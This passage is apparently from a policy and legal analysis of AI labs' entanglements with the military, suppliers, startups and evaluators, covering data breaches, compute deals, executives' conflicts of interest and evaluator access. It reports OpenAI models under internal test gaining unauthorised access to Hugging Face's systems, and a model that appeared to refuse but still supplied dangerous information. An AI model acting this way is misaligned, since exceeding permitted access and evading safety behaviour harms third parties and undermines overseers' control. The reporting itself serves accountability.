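Outsiders also can't be sure what the full contract contains. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI's denial may well be right, but proving it would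 require the final text.

### Startups that sell to the military

A dispute between a lab and the government can hurt the lab's startup partners even if they have done nothing wrong. In February the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. One partner switched to a rival model for its non-military work with the FDA.

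It is unclear what a contractor may still do. The Justice Department told Lin that the designation she was reviewing would not stop contractors using Claude for non-military work, or using it under a general licence to write software for military systems. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, lists these assurances. But Lin struck down that designation, and the one still in force rests on a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors and subcontractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption. A startup with military customers should therefore check its contracts before relying on the earlier assurances.

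### Who can see and stop the final use

| | Merge Labs' future medical device | Claude through Palantir, before its replacement | OpenAI's models in the Pentagon's classified cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use | Merge and the doctors running a trial; OpenAI only if it receives the data | The military, but not Anthropic | The military and, by OpenAI's account, OpenAI |
| Who can stop it | The patient, Merge, the ethics committee or the FDA | The military; Anthropic could only withhold later models | The military; OpenAI through its filters or by ending the contract |
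| Where the limits come from | Medical-device, research and privacy law | Anthropic's usage policy, through its partners | OpenAI's contract, the law and Pentagon policy |

The regulator of a medical device doesn't use the product and can keep it off the market. In defence, the Pentagon is the customer and also writes the policy on autonomous weapons. Congress and the courts can restrain the Pentagon, but they rarely see a particular use while it is happening. A lab that objects can refuse to supply its model, though the military may then use another lab's model, as it did after the dispute over Claude.

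The people at risk also have different protections. A patient in a Merge trial would sign a consent form, could leave the trial, and might have a legal claim if OpenAI misused the recordings. Someone the military watches or attacks hasn't consented and normally can't enforce a lab's usage policy. If a startup supplied the model without passing on the lab's limits, the lab might have a claim against the startup for breaking their agreement, but the person harmed would probably have no claim under it against either company.

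## Checking shared computers, software and suppliers

A lab and a startup that share infrastructure can harm each other even if neither misuses a model or breaks a contract. Companies rarely mention shared infrastructure in announcements or securities filings, so most of the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

### How to map what they share

It is easiest to start with a single product.

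1. Follow one piece of sensitive information, such as a file of antibody test results, from the moment the startup creates it until someone deletes it. Write down every outside service that receives it.
2. Compare the list with the startup's bills, log-in records and software inventory. Free tools never show up in the bills, and employees forget about accounts they opened for a trial.
3. Ask the lab for its suppliers too. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of companies that process customers' data for them, but those lists needn't include a vendor that only supplies training data.
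4. Mark the suppliers that appear on both sides, and ask the important ones whom they depend on in turn.
5. For each link, record who holds the passwords and who can cut it off. Then cut it off in a drill and time how long the startup takes to get working again.

The table is a starting point for what to expect. An API is the interface a startup's software uses to send requests to a lab's model. A fine-tuned model is one the startup has adapted with its own examples.

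| Shared item | What one party can see of the other | What fails if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | The lab receives the startup's requests and can measure its use | Every feature that needs the model |
| Hosted data | The host can usually read the files unless the startup alone holds the encryption key | Access to the files, or their secrecy |
| Fine-tuned model | The lab often holds both the examples and the adapted model | The model itself, if the startup can't download a copy |
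| Cloud account | An administrator may see everyone's files, programs and spending | All work in the account, including any backups kept there |
| Code packages | The authors normally see nothing, but a tampered package can read what the program reads | The program, or the secrecy of its passwords |
| Analytics tools | The toolmaker sees who uses a product and how | Usage statistics, or users' privacy |
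| Contractors | A contractor working for both sees whatever each lets it see | The work it does, or both clients' secrets |
| Data vendors | The vendor learns what each customer wants its models to do | The supply of training data, or the secrecy of research plans |

Contracts and settings can limit what the other side sees. This is harder with a restricted model, because the lab has a safety reason to monitor how people use it. A biosecurity startup may have to let the lab see some of its most sensitive questions.

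### Confidential data that a host can see

The FTC's concern about sensitive information in cloud partnerships also applies to smaller hosts. Fireworks AI is a startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In two breaches of the company in October 2026, hackers stole billing records, customers' datasets and the digital keys that give programs access to other systems, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

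*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares three customers' notices, which give an idea of how much one host can hold. Notion, which makes workplace software, said the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI assistant. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had records of its coding agents' work exposed, with passwords still in them. An intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off, presumably because the activity looked like a supplier's normal work.

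The thieves could reach much of this because Fireworks had access to it, even if its staff never looked at it. For a startup like Red Queen Bio, the equivalent of those chat transcripts would be a list of questions about where countermeasures fail, which could reveal a research plan even if no results leaked. David advises companies to send a supplier as little data as possible, limit what each key can access, and practise cutting the supplier off quickly.

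The second breach began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks' customers probably had no contract with that provider, which is the reason to ask suppliers about their own suppliers.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI

Mixpanel sells software that tracks how people use websites. OpenAI used it on the site where developers manage their API accounts, so a startup building on OpenAI's models could have data at Mixpanel without choosing Mixpanel as a supplier.

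Mixpanel discovered a text-message phishing campaign on November 8, 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says Mixpanel learned the next day that an attacker had copied a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, and on November 25 it gave OpenAI the affected data. OpenAI published its notice a day later and began telling users directly.

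The data exposed in the breach at Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, could include names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account numbers. It did not include prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI warned that criminals could use the data to write convincing fake messages, which is a danger for a startup whose employees have access to a restricted model. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers. In December it corrected its notice to say that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, and said it had already told them.

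OpenAI gave transparency as its reason for the notice and cited no legal duty. Most American breach laws probably didn't require one, because they cover more sensitive details, such as a name together with a Social Security number. European law is broader and requires a supplier that handles personal data for a business customer to tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. That customer must then tell the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

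### Mercor and its customers

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software package that passes a company's requests to different AI models. The attack exposed more than 2,500 organizations, according to OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). Mercor was using the package.

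Mercor told its experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30. It first emailed them in early April, while it was still investigating. It sent the full notice, with an offer of two years of credit monitoring, on June 25, almost three months after the intrusion ended.

In a public update the same day, Mercor (2026) said that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The Next Web (2026) reported that a lawsuit had put the number exposed at more than 40,000. Both could be true, since 40,000 is about 0.8% of five million. At least seven class actions followed the breach, and OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometrics and computer screenshots among the exposed data.

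Much less is public about what the labs lost. Mercor said the effect on customers' information was very limited because many of them work on their own platforms, and that it had given each customer the findings that concerned it. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, but by June Mercor said all frontier labs had increased their business with it. The breach may also have affected another supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that information from the Mercor breach helped a worker at an Anthropic contractor gain access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations.

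The letter to experts doesn't cite the law that required it, but Massachusetts published it, and that state requires companies to notify residents and state officials when certain personal information leaks. Every American state has a similar law. Since January 2026, California has generally required notice within 30 days of discovery, though a company may delay notice if it needs more time to determine the breach's scope.

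These laws protect people's personal information and do not cover trade secrets. If a supplier lost a lab's training methods or a startup's map of biological threats, its duty to disclose the loss would depend mainly on the contract. Free software packages often come with no promise to disclose such losses. In May 2026, a compromised package called TanStack affected two OpenAI employees' devices. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) reported that the thieves took a limited number of credentials. It added that OpenAI had to replace the certificates that prove its software is genuine, so its Mac users needed to update their apps.

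### When a lab's testing affects an outside company

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear any risk from the test.

Hugging Face was also the first to tell the public. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence of its own role on July 20 and announced it on July 21, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

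OpenAI (2026) said it was investigating jointly with Hugging Face, had given the company trusted access to its models for use in defence, and was notifying the owners of other services involved. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to go further by providing $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and releasing the details so that others could study them. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when TechSpot covered them. It partly met the second in August, when it published a 37-page report and two independent research groups published a longer analysis based partly on records that OpenAI had given them.

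OpenAI's announcement did not cite a law requiring it to notify or help Hugging Face. Frontier AI laws have incident-reporting rules, but a report to a government doesn't necessarily reach the company harmed. A startup that has a contract with a lab can at least ask the lab to promise prompt notice, but most companies that a lab's test might affect have no such contract.

### Losing a service

A service can fail a customer while it is running normally. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records of the intrusion with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

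Hugging Face advised having a capable model checked and ready before an emergency, and said it was not arguing against safety measures. A biosecurity startup could face the same problem in an outbreak, when it urgently needs to analyse material that a lab's filters are designed to block. Trusted access should help, but only if the lab has already approved the startup for that kind of work.

Ordinary outages are easier to plan for, provided the backup is separate. Suppose a startup can use either of two models, each of which is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about half a minute a year. But if both run in the same cloud, and the cloud causes half of each model's downtime, the startup will lose both for more than four hours a year. Buying a second model through the same Amazon account therefore protects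 the startup well against a problem at one lab, but little against a problem at Amazon.

### How compute deals bind companies together

Labs need more computing power than they can build themselves. Chip makers want large, dependable buyers. Young cloud companies need chips and a customer whose promise to pay will persuade others to lend to them. A single deal can meet all three needs, but a problem at one company then quickly spreads to the others.

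In November 2026 the cloud startup TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. At full power, that capacity would use about as much electricity as 380,000 average American homes. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that OpenAI will be the only tenant and that TensorWave expects to deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027. The companies didn't disclose the price.

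All the chips will come from AMD, whose venture arm has invested in TensorWave. Under an agreement from October 2025, OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if it deploys enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rises far enough. AMD therefore has a financial interest in TensorWave, which depends on the rent OpenAI pays, and OpenAI has a financial interest in AMD's success.

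TensorWave raised $350 million in June. Building 457 megawatts would cost about $23 billion, some 65 times as much, based on a common industry estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt for data centres with their chips. The actual cost may differ a lot, but TensorWave will almost certainly need outside money, which OpenAI's promise to pay helps it raise. If OpenAI cut back, TensorWave would have to find new tenants for a great deal of specialised equipment, and AMD could lose sales and the value of its investment. If TensorWave delivered late, OpenAI might have to ration its models or raise prices for the startups that use them.

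One benefit is that OpenAI becomes less dependent on Nvidia, so a shortage of Nvidia's chips should hurt it less. A small startup can't do much about AMD's finances, but it can ask the lab which customers would lose service first in a shortage, and whether buyers who use free credits would be among them.

A startup that moves away from a lab may become more dependent on a chip maker. Nvidia has invested in Fireworks, and in September 2026 it announced a $13 billion deal for Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia expects openly available models to become an important source of revenue as large customers, including OpenAI, develop their own chips. If a startup replaced OpenAI's models with one downloaded from Hugging Face and run through Fireworks on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would have a financial interest in each of the startup's new suppliers.

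### What supply-chain rules require

The United States has no general law that makes private companies map their suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes guidance on how to do it. It advises organisations to rank suppliers by importance, check them before signing, put security requirements into contracts, include suppliers in emergency plans, and decide in advance what happens when the relationship ends. Private companies can generally ignore this advice unless a customer or regulator makes it binding. Bank regulators give banks more specific guidance on suppliers, and can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

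The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their technology service contracts and to include certain terms in those contracts, as Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* explains. European regulators used the registers to decide which suppliers the financial system depends on most. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list on November 18, 2025.

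A designated supplier has to assess its risks every year, report to the authorities and accept inspections on its premises, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Financial firms remain responsible for their own dependence on it. The list of designated suppliers has 19 companies, which TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes as a mix of cloud companies, data-centre operators, telecoms companies and financial-technology specialists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) argued that some companies left off the list might meet the criteria, and noted that regulators will update it every year.

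Britain's version took effect on July 13, 2026, when regulators began to oversee parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties". In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. These companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to EIN Presswire's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*.

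No company whose main business is developing frontier models is on either list. The closest case is Google Cloud, which is on both and has the same parent company as DeepMind. But the British oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, so listing Google Cloud doesn't automatically bring Gemini under it. Regulators overseeing Amazon may make the computers that run Claude more reliable without examining Claude itself. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but that label restricts purchases from a supplier and doesn't put it under supervision.

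Britain may eventually add a lab, but the Treasury would have to find that a failure at the lab could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside companies' AI in 53% of the AI systems that financial firms considered most important (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). That figure covers all outside suppliers, so it doesn't establish that the financial system depends on any one lab.

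These regimes do little for a startup in a sensitive field unless it sells to financial firms. DORA makes banks look at important subcontractors, so a bank that buys a startup's software may ask which lab's model it uses, but the law doesn't require anyone to ask an antibody company the same question. The EU's broader cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires many health and drug-research organisations to manage risks from their direct suppliers, but it generally exempts small companies. A biosecurity startup with 20 employees could therefore keep its most dangerous findings with the same host as the lab that funds it, and neither DORA nor NIS2 would normally require either company to check what that host can see.

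## Conflicts of interest among executives and evaluators

A lab's ties to a startup can enrich individuals as well as the two companies. If a lab's chief executive owns shares in a startup, an investment by the lab can make those shares more valuable, even if the lab later loses money on the deal. Evaluators, the outside groups that test labs' models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, also have a conflict of interest when they depend on a lab for money or access.

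Judging a possible conflict requires knowing who gains personally if the tie goes ahead, who made the decision, and what each of them knew. Personal gain includes shares, family holdings, jobs and the hope of future grants. Recusal works only if it covers the steps that shaped the decision, because an executive who proposes a deal and chooses the negotiators has a lot of influence even without voting on it. The directors who vote need to know about the executive's interest. The executive may also know what the lab's next model can do before the startup's other investors do.

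### Red Queen Bio and Merge Labs

Altman and Seligman received shares in Red Queen Bio through OpenAI's deal. Both had earlier invested in Helix Nano, the company Red Queen Bio grew out of. Kwon, who explained the deal to the press, also had an indirect stake through Y Combinator. Seetharaman reported that Kwon's stake was worth less than $2,500, which is too little to influence a senior executive, but gave no value for Altman's or Seligman's shares.

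OpenAI said that its chief compliance officer and directors without a conflict reviewed and approved the investment. The directors' approval counts for more, because the compliance officer works for a company that Altman runs. Altman and Seligman might have received shares in Red Queen Bio even if OpenAI had not invested, since shareholders often get a stake in a business that their company spins out. But a funding round led by a well-known lab probably made the shares worth more. On the public facts, this was a sound process, though it would be more convincing if OpenAI also said who first suggested the investment and whether Altman had discussed it with colleagues.

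The Merge Labs investment is harder to assess because OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who approved it. Altman sits on the startup's board but owns no equity in it, according to a spokesperson quoted in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. If he still owns none, he has less to gain from a high share price than he did at Red Queen Bio.

But he has duties to both companies, and their interests differ. OpenAI wants to pay a low price for Merge's shares, and Merge wants a high one. They could also disagree about who owns a model trained on patients' brain recordings. Altman can't properly represent both sides, so each company needs someone else to make its decisions about the other. He would also have a financial interest if he received shares later, as founders and directors often do, or if his family or its funds own any.

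### Helion and Stoke Space

The best-documented conflict involves Helion, a startup trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. GeekWire reported that Altman owns roughly a third of Helion and chaired its board from 2015 until March 2026. In early 2026, when Helion was running short of cash, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in the startup's next funding round.

The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. Altman's stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the old valuation. If the new valuation included $1 billion of new investment and he bought no more shares, his stake would have been worth about $10.4 billion. He would have gained almost $9 billion on paper from a round in which OpenAI would have invested $500 million.

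Altman has pledged his startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit that he uses to make other investments. Helion's shares would be hard to sell quickly, but a higher valuation could let him borrow more without selling anything.

OpenAI refused to invest in Helion. Mint reported that employees who examined the proposal doubted the company's technology, and that some avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court. The refusal is good evidence that Altman could not simply direct OpenAI's money to his own companies. But the employees' caution shows a problem that recusal does not solve, because they still knew whose investment they were judging.

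OpenAI did sign an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion then cited the agreement in talks with investors. By April, Helion was planning a smaller round of $250 million at a $15 billion valuation, which Thrive Capital, another large OpenAI investor, was expected to lead. At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth around $4.5 billion. A supply contract can therefore raise the value of an executive's shares even when the lab declines to buy shares itself.

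Altman testified in May 2026 that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. Asked what this meant, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". But he had helped to start the process. He also testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*.

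There is a reasonable case for Altman's involvement, since he knows Helion well and said that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI looking for energy and computing power. OpenAI needs a lot of electricity, and it would be odd for it to ignore a possible supplier because Altman believed in it early. But the board could use his knowledge without letting him promote the deal. He could answer written questions about Helion while someone who doesn't report to him compares it with other suppliers.

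While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman also asked it to take part in Helion's funding round. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have considered Helion a good investment, but it also had a reason to please Altman. Recusal inside OpenAI would not address this conflict, because OpenAI's board doesn't vote on SoftBank's investments.

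In the summer of 2025, Altman proposed that OpenAI acquire the rocket maker Stoke Space, or take a controlling stake in it, to build data centres in space. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, now the couple's family office. In December, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active, but Mint reported that the companies continued to discuss a rocket-launch agreement in 2026.

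### The stakes shown in court

Much of this became public through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. On May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The values are from the end of 2025.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Fusion power | $1.7 billion, rounded up |
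| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |

The list also included Formation Bio, a drug developer, so at least two of the nine companies work in biology. Altman's stake in Retro is worth more than seven times what Red Queen Bio has raised in total.

The size of a deal does not reliably indicate the size of an executive's conflict of interest. OpenAI's computing deal with Cerebras was worth $10 billion, while its data deal with Reddit was worth $200 million. But Altman's Cerebras stake was small by his standards, and his Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024.

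He helped negotiate the Reddit deal. He said that it arose from mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context, and that the board would approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". The arrangement may have been sensible, but "recusal" is misleading because he negotiated under supervision.

Altman's outside stakes matter more because he has no direct equity in OpenAI. Public companies usually pay their top executives partly in shares and discourage large outside holdings, so that the executives lose money when the company does. Altman's salary was $66,000 in 2024. If OpenAI overpaid a startup by $90 million and he owned a third of that startup, he could gain up to $30 million on paper and would lose nothing as an OpenAI shareholder. He told the Senate in 2023 that he does the job because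 he loves it, which may well be true but doesn't remove the financial incentive.

Colleagues can also have an interest in the deals that a recused executive leaves to them. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Altman recused himself from a decision about one of those startups and left it to Brockman, the decision would still not be independent.

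*OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that Musk lost the case. The trial was mainly about whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its original mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether the company approved each deal properly.

### The inquiries and OpenAI's replies

James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026, that the committee was investigating whether companies use nonprofit money to inflate the value of startups in which their executives hold shares. He asked for every conflict policy OpenAI has had for directors and officers, documents about its audit committee going back to 2015, and a briefing on how it identifies conflicts. After Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, a new board had set up the audit committee to review conflicts. The Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam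 Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) noted that the audit committee's findings had never become public.

Comer's letter was a request for information, which has less force than a subpoena. It set a deadline of May 22, and the committee doesn't appear to have published any findings since.

In a letter on May 12, ten Republican attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's IPO filings with particular care. They argued that state pension funds will be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once the company joins stock market indexes (Bloomberg Government, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*, 2026). They also accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" (West Virginia Attorney General, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*), but they did not sue.

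The SEC declined to comment. OpenAI submitted its draft filing in June. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of deals with insiders. The listing is now due in 2027, so the SEC's review may continue for months. The agency normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after a review ends, so outsiders should then learn whether its staff asked about Altman's investments.

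The letter about conflicts is separate from a larger inquiry by 42 attorneys general, which concerns advertising, data and the treatment of minors (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

OpenAI's main reply has come from its chairman, Bret Taylor, who testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Helion said that Altman had recused himself and left its board so that Helion and OpenAI could explore working together.

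OpenAI's defenders can also point out that Musk owns a competing AI company and that Comer had supported his work on the government's cost-cutting programme. This is a reason to be careful with the critics' accusations, but it doesn't affect the figures in the court exhibit. Taylor's testimony would be more convincing if OpenAI published its conflict policy and how often the audit committee had refused or changed a deal.

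### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law allows a company to do business with its own directors and officers. Section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law, which the legislature rewrote in March 2025, provides three ways to protect such a deal from a legal challenge over the conflict of interest.

1. A majority of the disinterested directors on the board, or on one of its committees, approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, after learning the material facts.
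2. Disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
3. The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Any one of the three methods is enough. If most directors have an interest in the deal, the first method requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

OpenAI's account of the Red Queen Bio approval fits the first method if the directors knew what Altman and Seligman stood to receive. The material facts also include any part the interested person played in starting or negotiating the deal. Altman was therefore free to propose an investment in Helion, but for this protection to apply, the directors would have had to know that the idea was his. Outsiders can't determine from an announcement that an executive "was recused" whether the directors knew these facts.

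Interests too small to affect someone's judgement don't count under the law, and that would include Kwon's $2,500. Close relationships do matter, so a director who owned no part of a startup but had financial ties to someone who did might not count as disinterested.

Delaware law also restricts executives from taking business opportunities that belong to their company. OpenAI might have wanted to develop brain interfaces itself, for example. A board can give up such an opportunity in advance, so a careful reviewer of Merge Labs would check whether OpenAI's board did so before Altman helped found the startup.

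These rules protect the company and its shareholders, who are normally the only people able to sue. As a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group has a wider duty that extends to people materially affected by its conduct. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and while the company is private, those suing must together own at least 2% of its shares. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which makes 2% worth $25 billion. Once OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares will be enough.

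### What the attorneys general's agreements add

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the plan if certain conditions were met. California set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware did so in a statement of no objection.

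The most important condition for outsiders requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require protective measures, including stopping the release of a model. The committee's chair may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but is not one of its directors.

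These conditions go beyond Delaware's conflict rules because they concern harm to the public and state officials can hold OpenAI to them. But they were written for OpenAI's own models and safety practices. Letting a startup use a version of GPT-Rosalind with fewer refusals looks like a safety decision, while buying shares in that startup looks more like an ordinary investment, even if the money pays for riskier work. The conditions also leave executives' personal investments mainly to corporate law and OpenAI's policy.

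California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over safety in November 2026. Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit doesn't concern Altman's investments.

### Why proper approval doesn't make a deal safe

If everything OpenAI said about the Red Queen Bio approval is correct, and if the directors knew all the facts and the price was fair, that would settle whether Altman and Seligman used OpenAI's money to enrich themselves. Even then, the directors could have approved the deal without asking who would see the startup's map of biological threats, how it would store the results, or what would happen if a lab employee with access left for another company.

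A conflict of interest can be serious without adding much to public danger. Altman's $633 million stake in Stripe creates a serious conflict whenever OpenAI negotiates with the company, but a bad contract for payment software would mostly cost OpenAI money. A conflict adds to public danger when it gives someone a reason to ignore a warning, for instance if a delay for safety tests would lower the value of that person's shares.

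OpenAI directors with no stake in a startup can review the price of an investment in it, but they still want OpenAI to succeed and may know little about viruses. A deal in a sensitive field therefore also needs a risk review by an expert in that field who doesn't profit from either company. OpenAI may have done this for Red Queen Bio, but it has publicly described only who approved the investment.

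### SecureBio's grant

Such a reviewer can be hard to find, because many of the specialists who evaluate AI models get money or access from the labs. SecureBio, a nonprofit, has an AI team that tests models for biological risks and a separate Detection team that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave the Detection team $17.2 million to shorten the wait between collecting a sample and getting a usable result, from fourteen days to three.

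The SecureBio grant was large for the Foundation, which gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in all of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion. If a damning evaluation cut that value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.67 billion on paper, almost 100 times what it gave SecureBio. The Foundation therefore has a strong financial interest in what evaluators publish about OpenAI, whether or not it ever acts on that interest.

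SecureBio says the grant can pay only for Detection and places no limits on what anyone there may research or publish. The AI team has its own leadership and budget. These are good safeguards against direct pressure, but employees can still see that a harsh report might make the next grant less likely.

There is some evidence that the separation works. In April 2026, while the grant was still under discussion, the AI team published a critical evaluation of GPT-5.5. The team found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a closely related solution containing much of the same information. SecureBio had a strong reason to avoid criticism at the time, though one critical report can't rule out gradual softening over several years.

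OpenAI also paid SecureBio's costs for that evaluation, as labs commonly do. This is a more direct tie than the grant, because the money goes to the team doing the testing.

### The terms for assessors inside OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on labs for access. A lab can refuse to show them an unreleased model or its internal records, and an evaluator may worry that it will lose access if it publishes harsh findings. This gives the lab influence even over groups that take no money from it.

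In September 2026 Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. In November OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four assessors that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting without being forced to, but agreed that the pilots fell short of the promise.

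Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing, equipment and workspace. Each participant needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

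Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. This is a serious limit because outsiders know least about those models, which may be the most capable. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has power over releases, will receive the full version. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

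Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information from them for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, and it chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine disclosed that it has a conflict of interest too, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain these conditions publicly an essential part of the deal.

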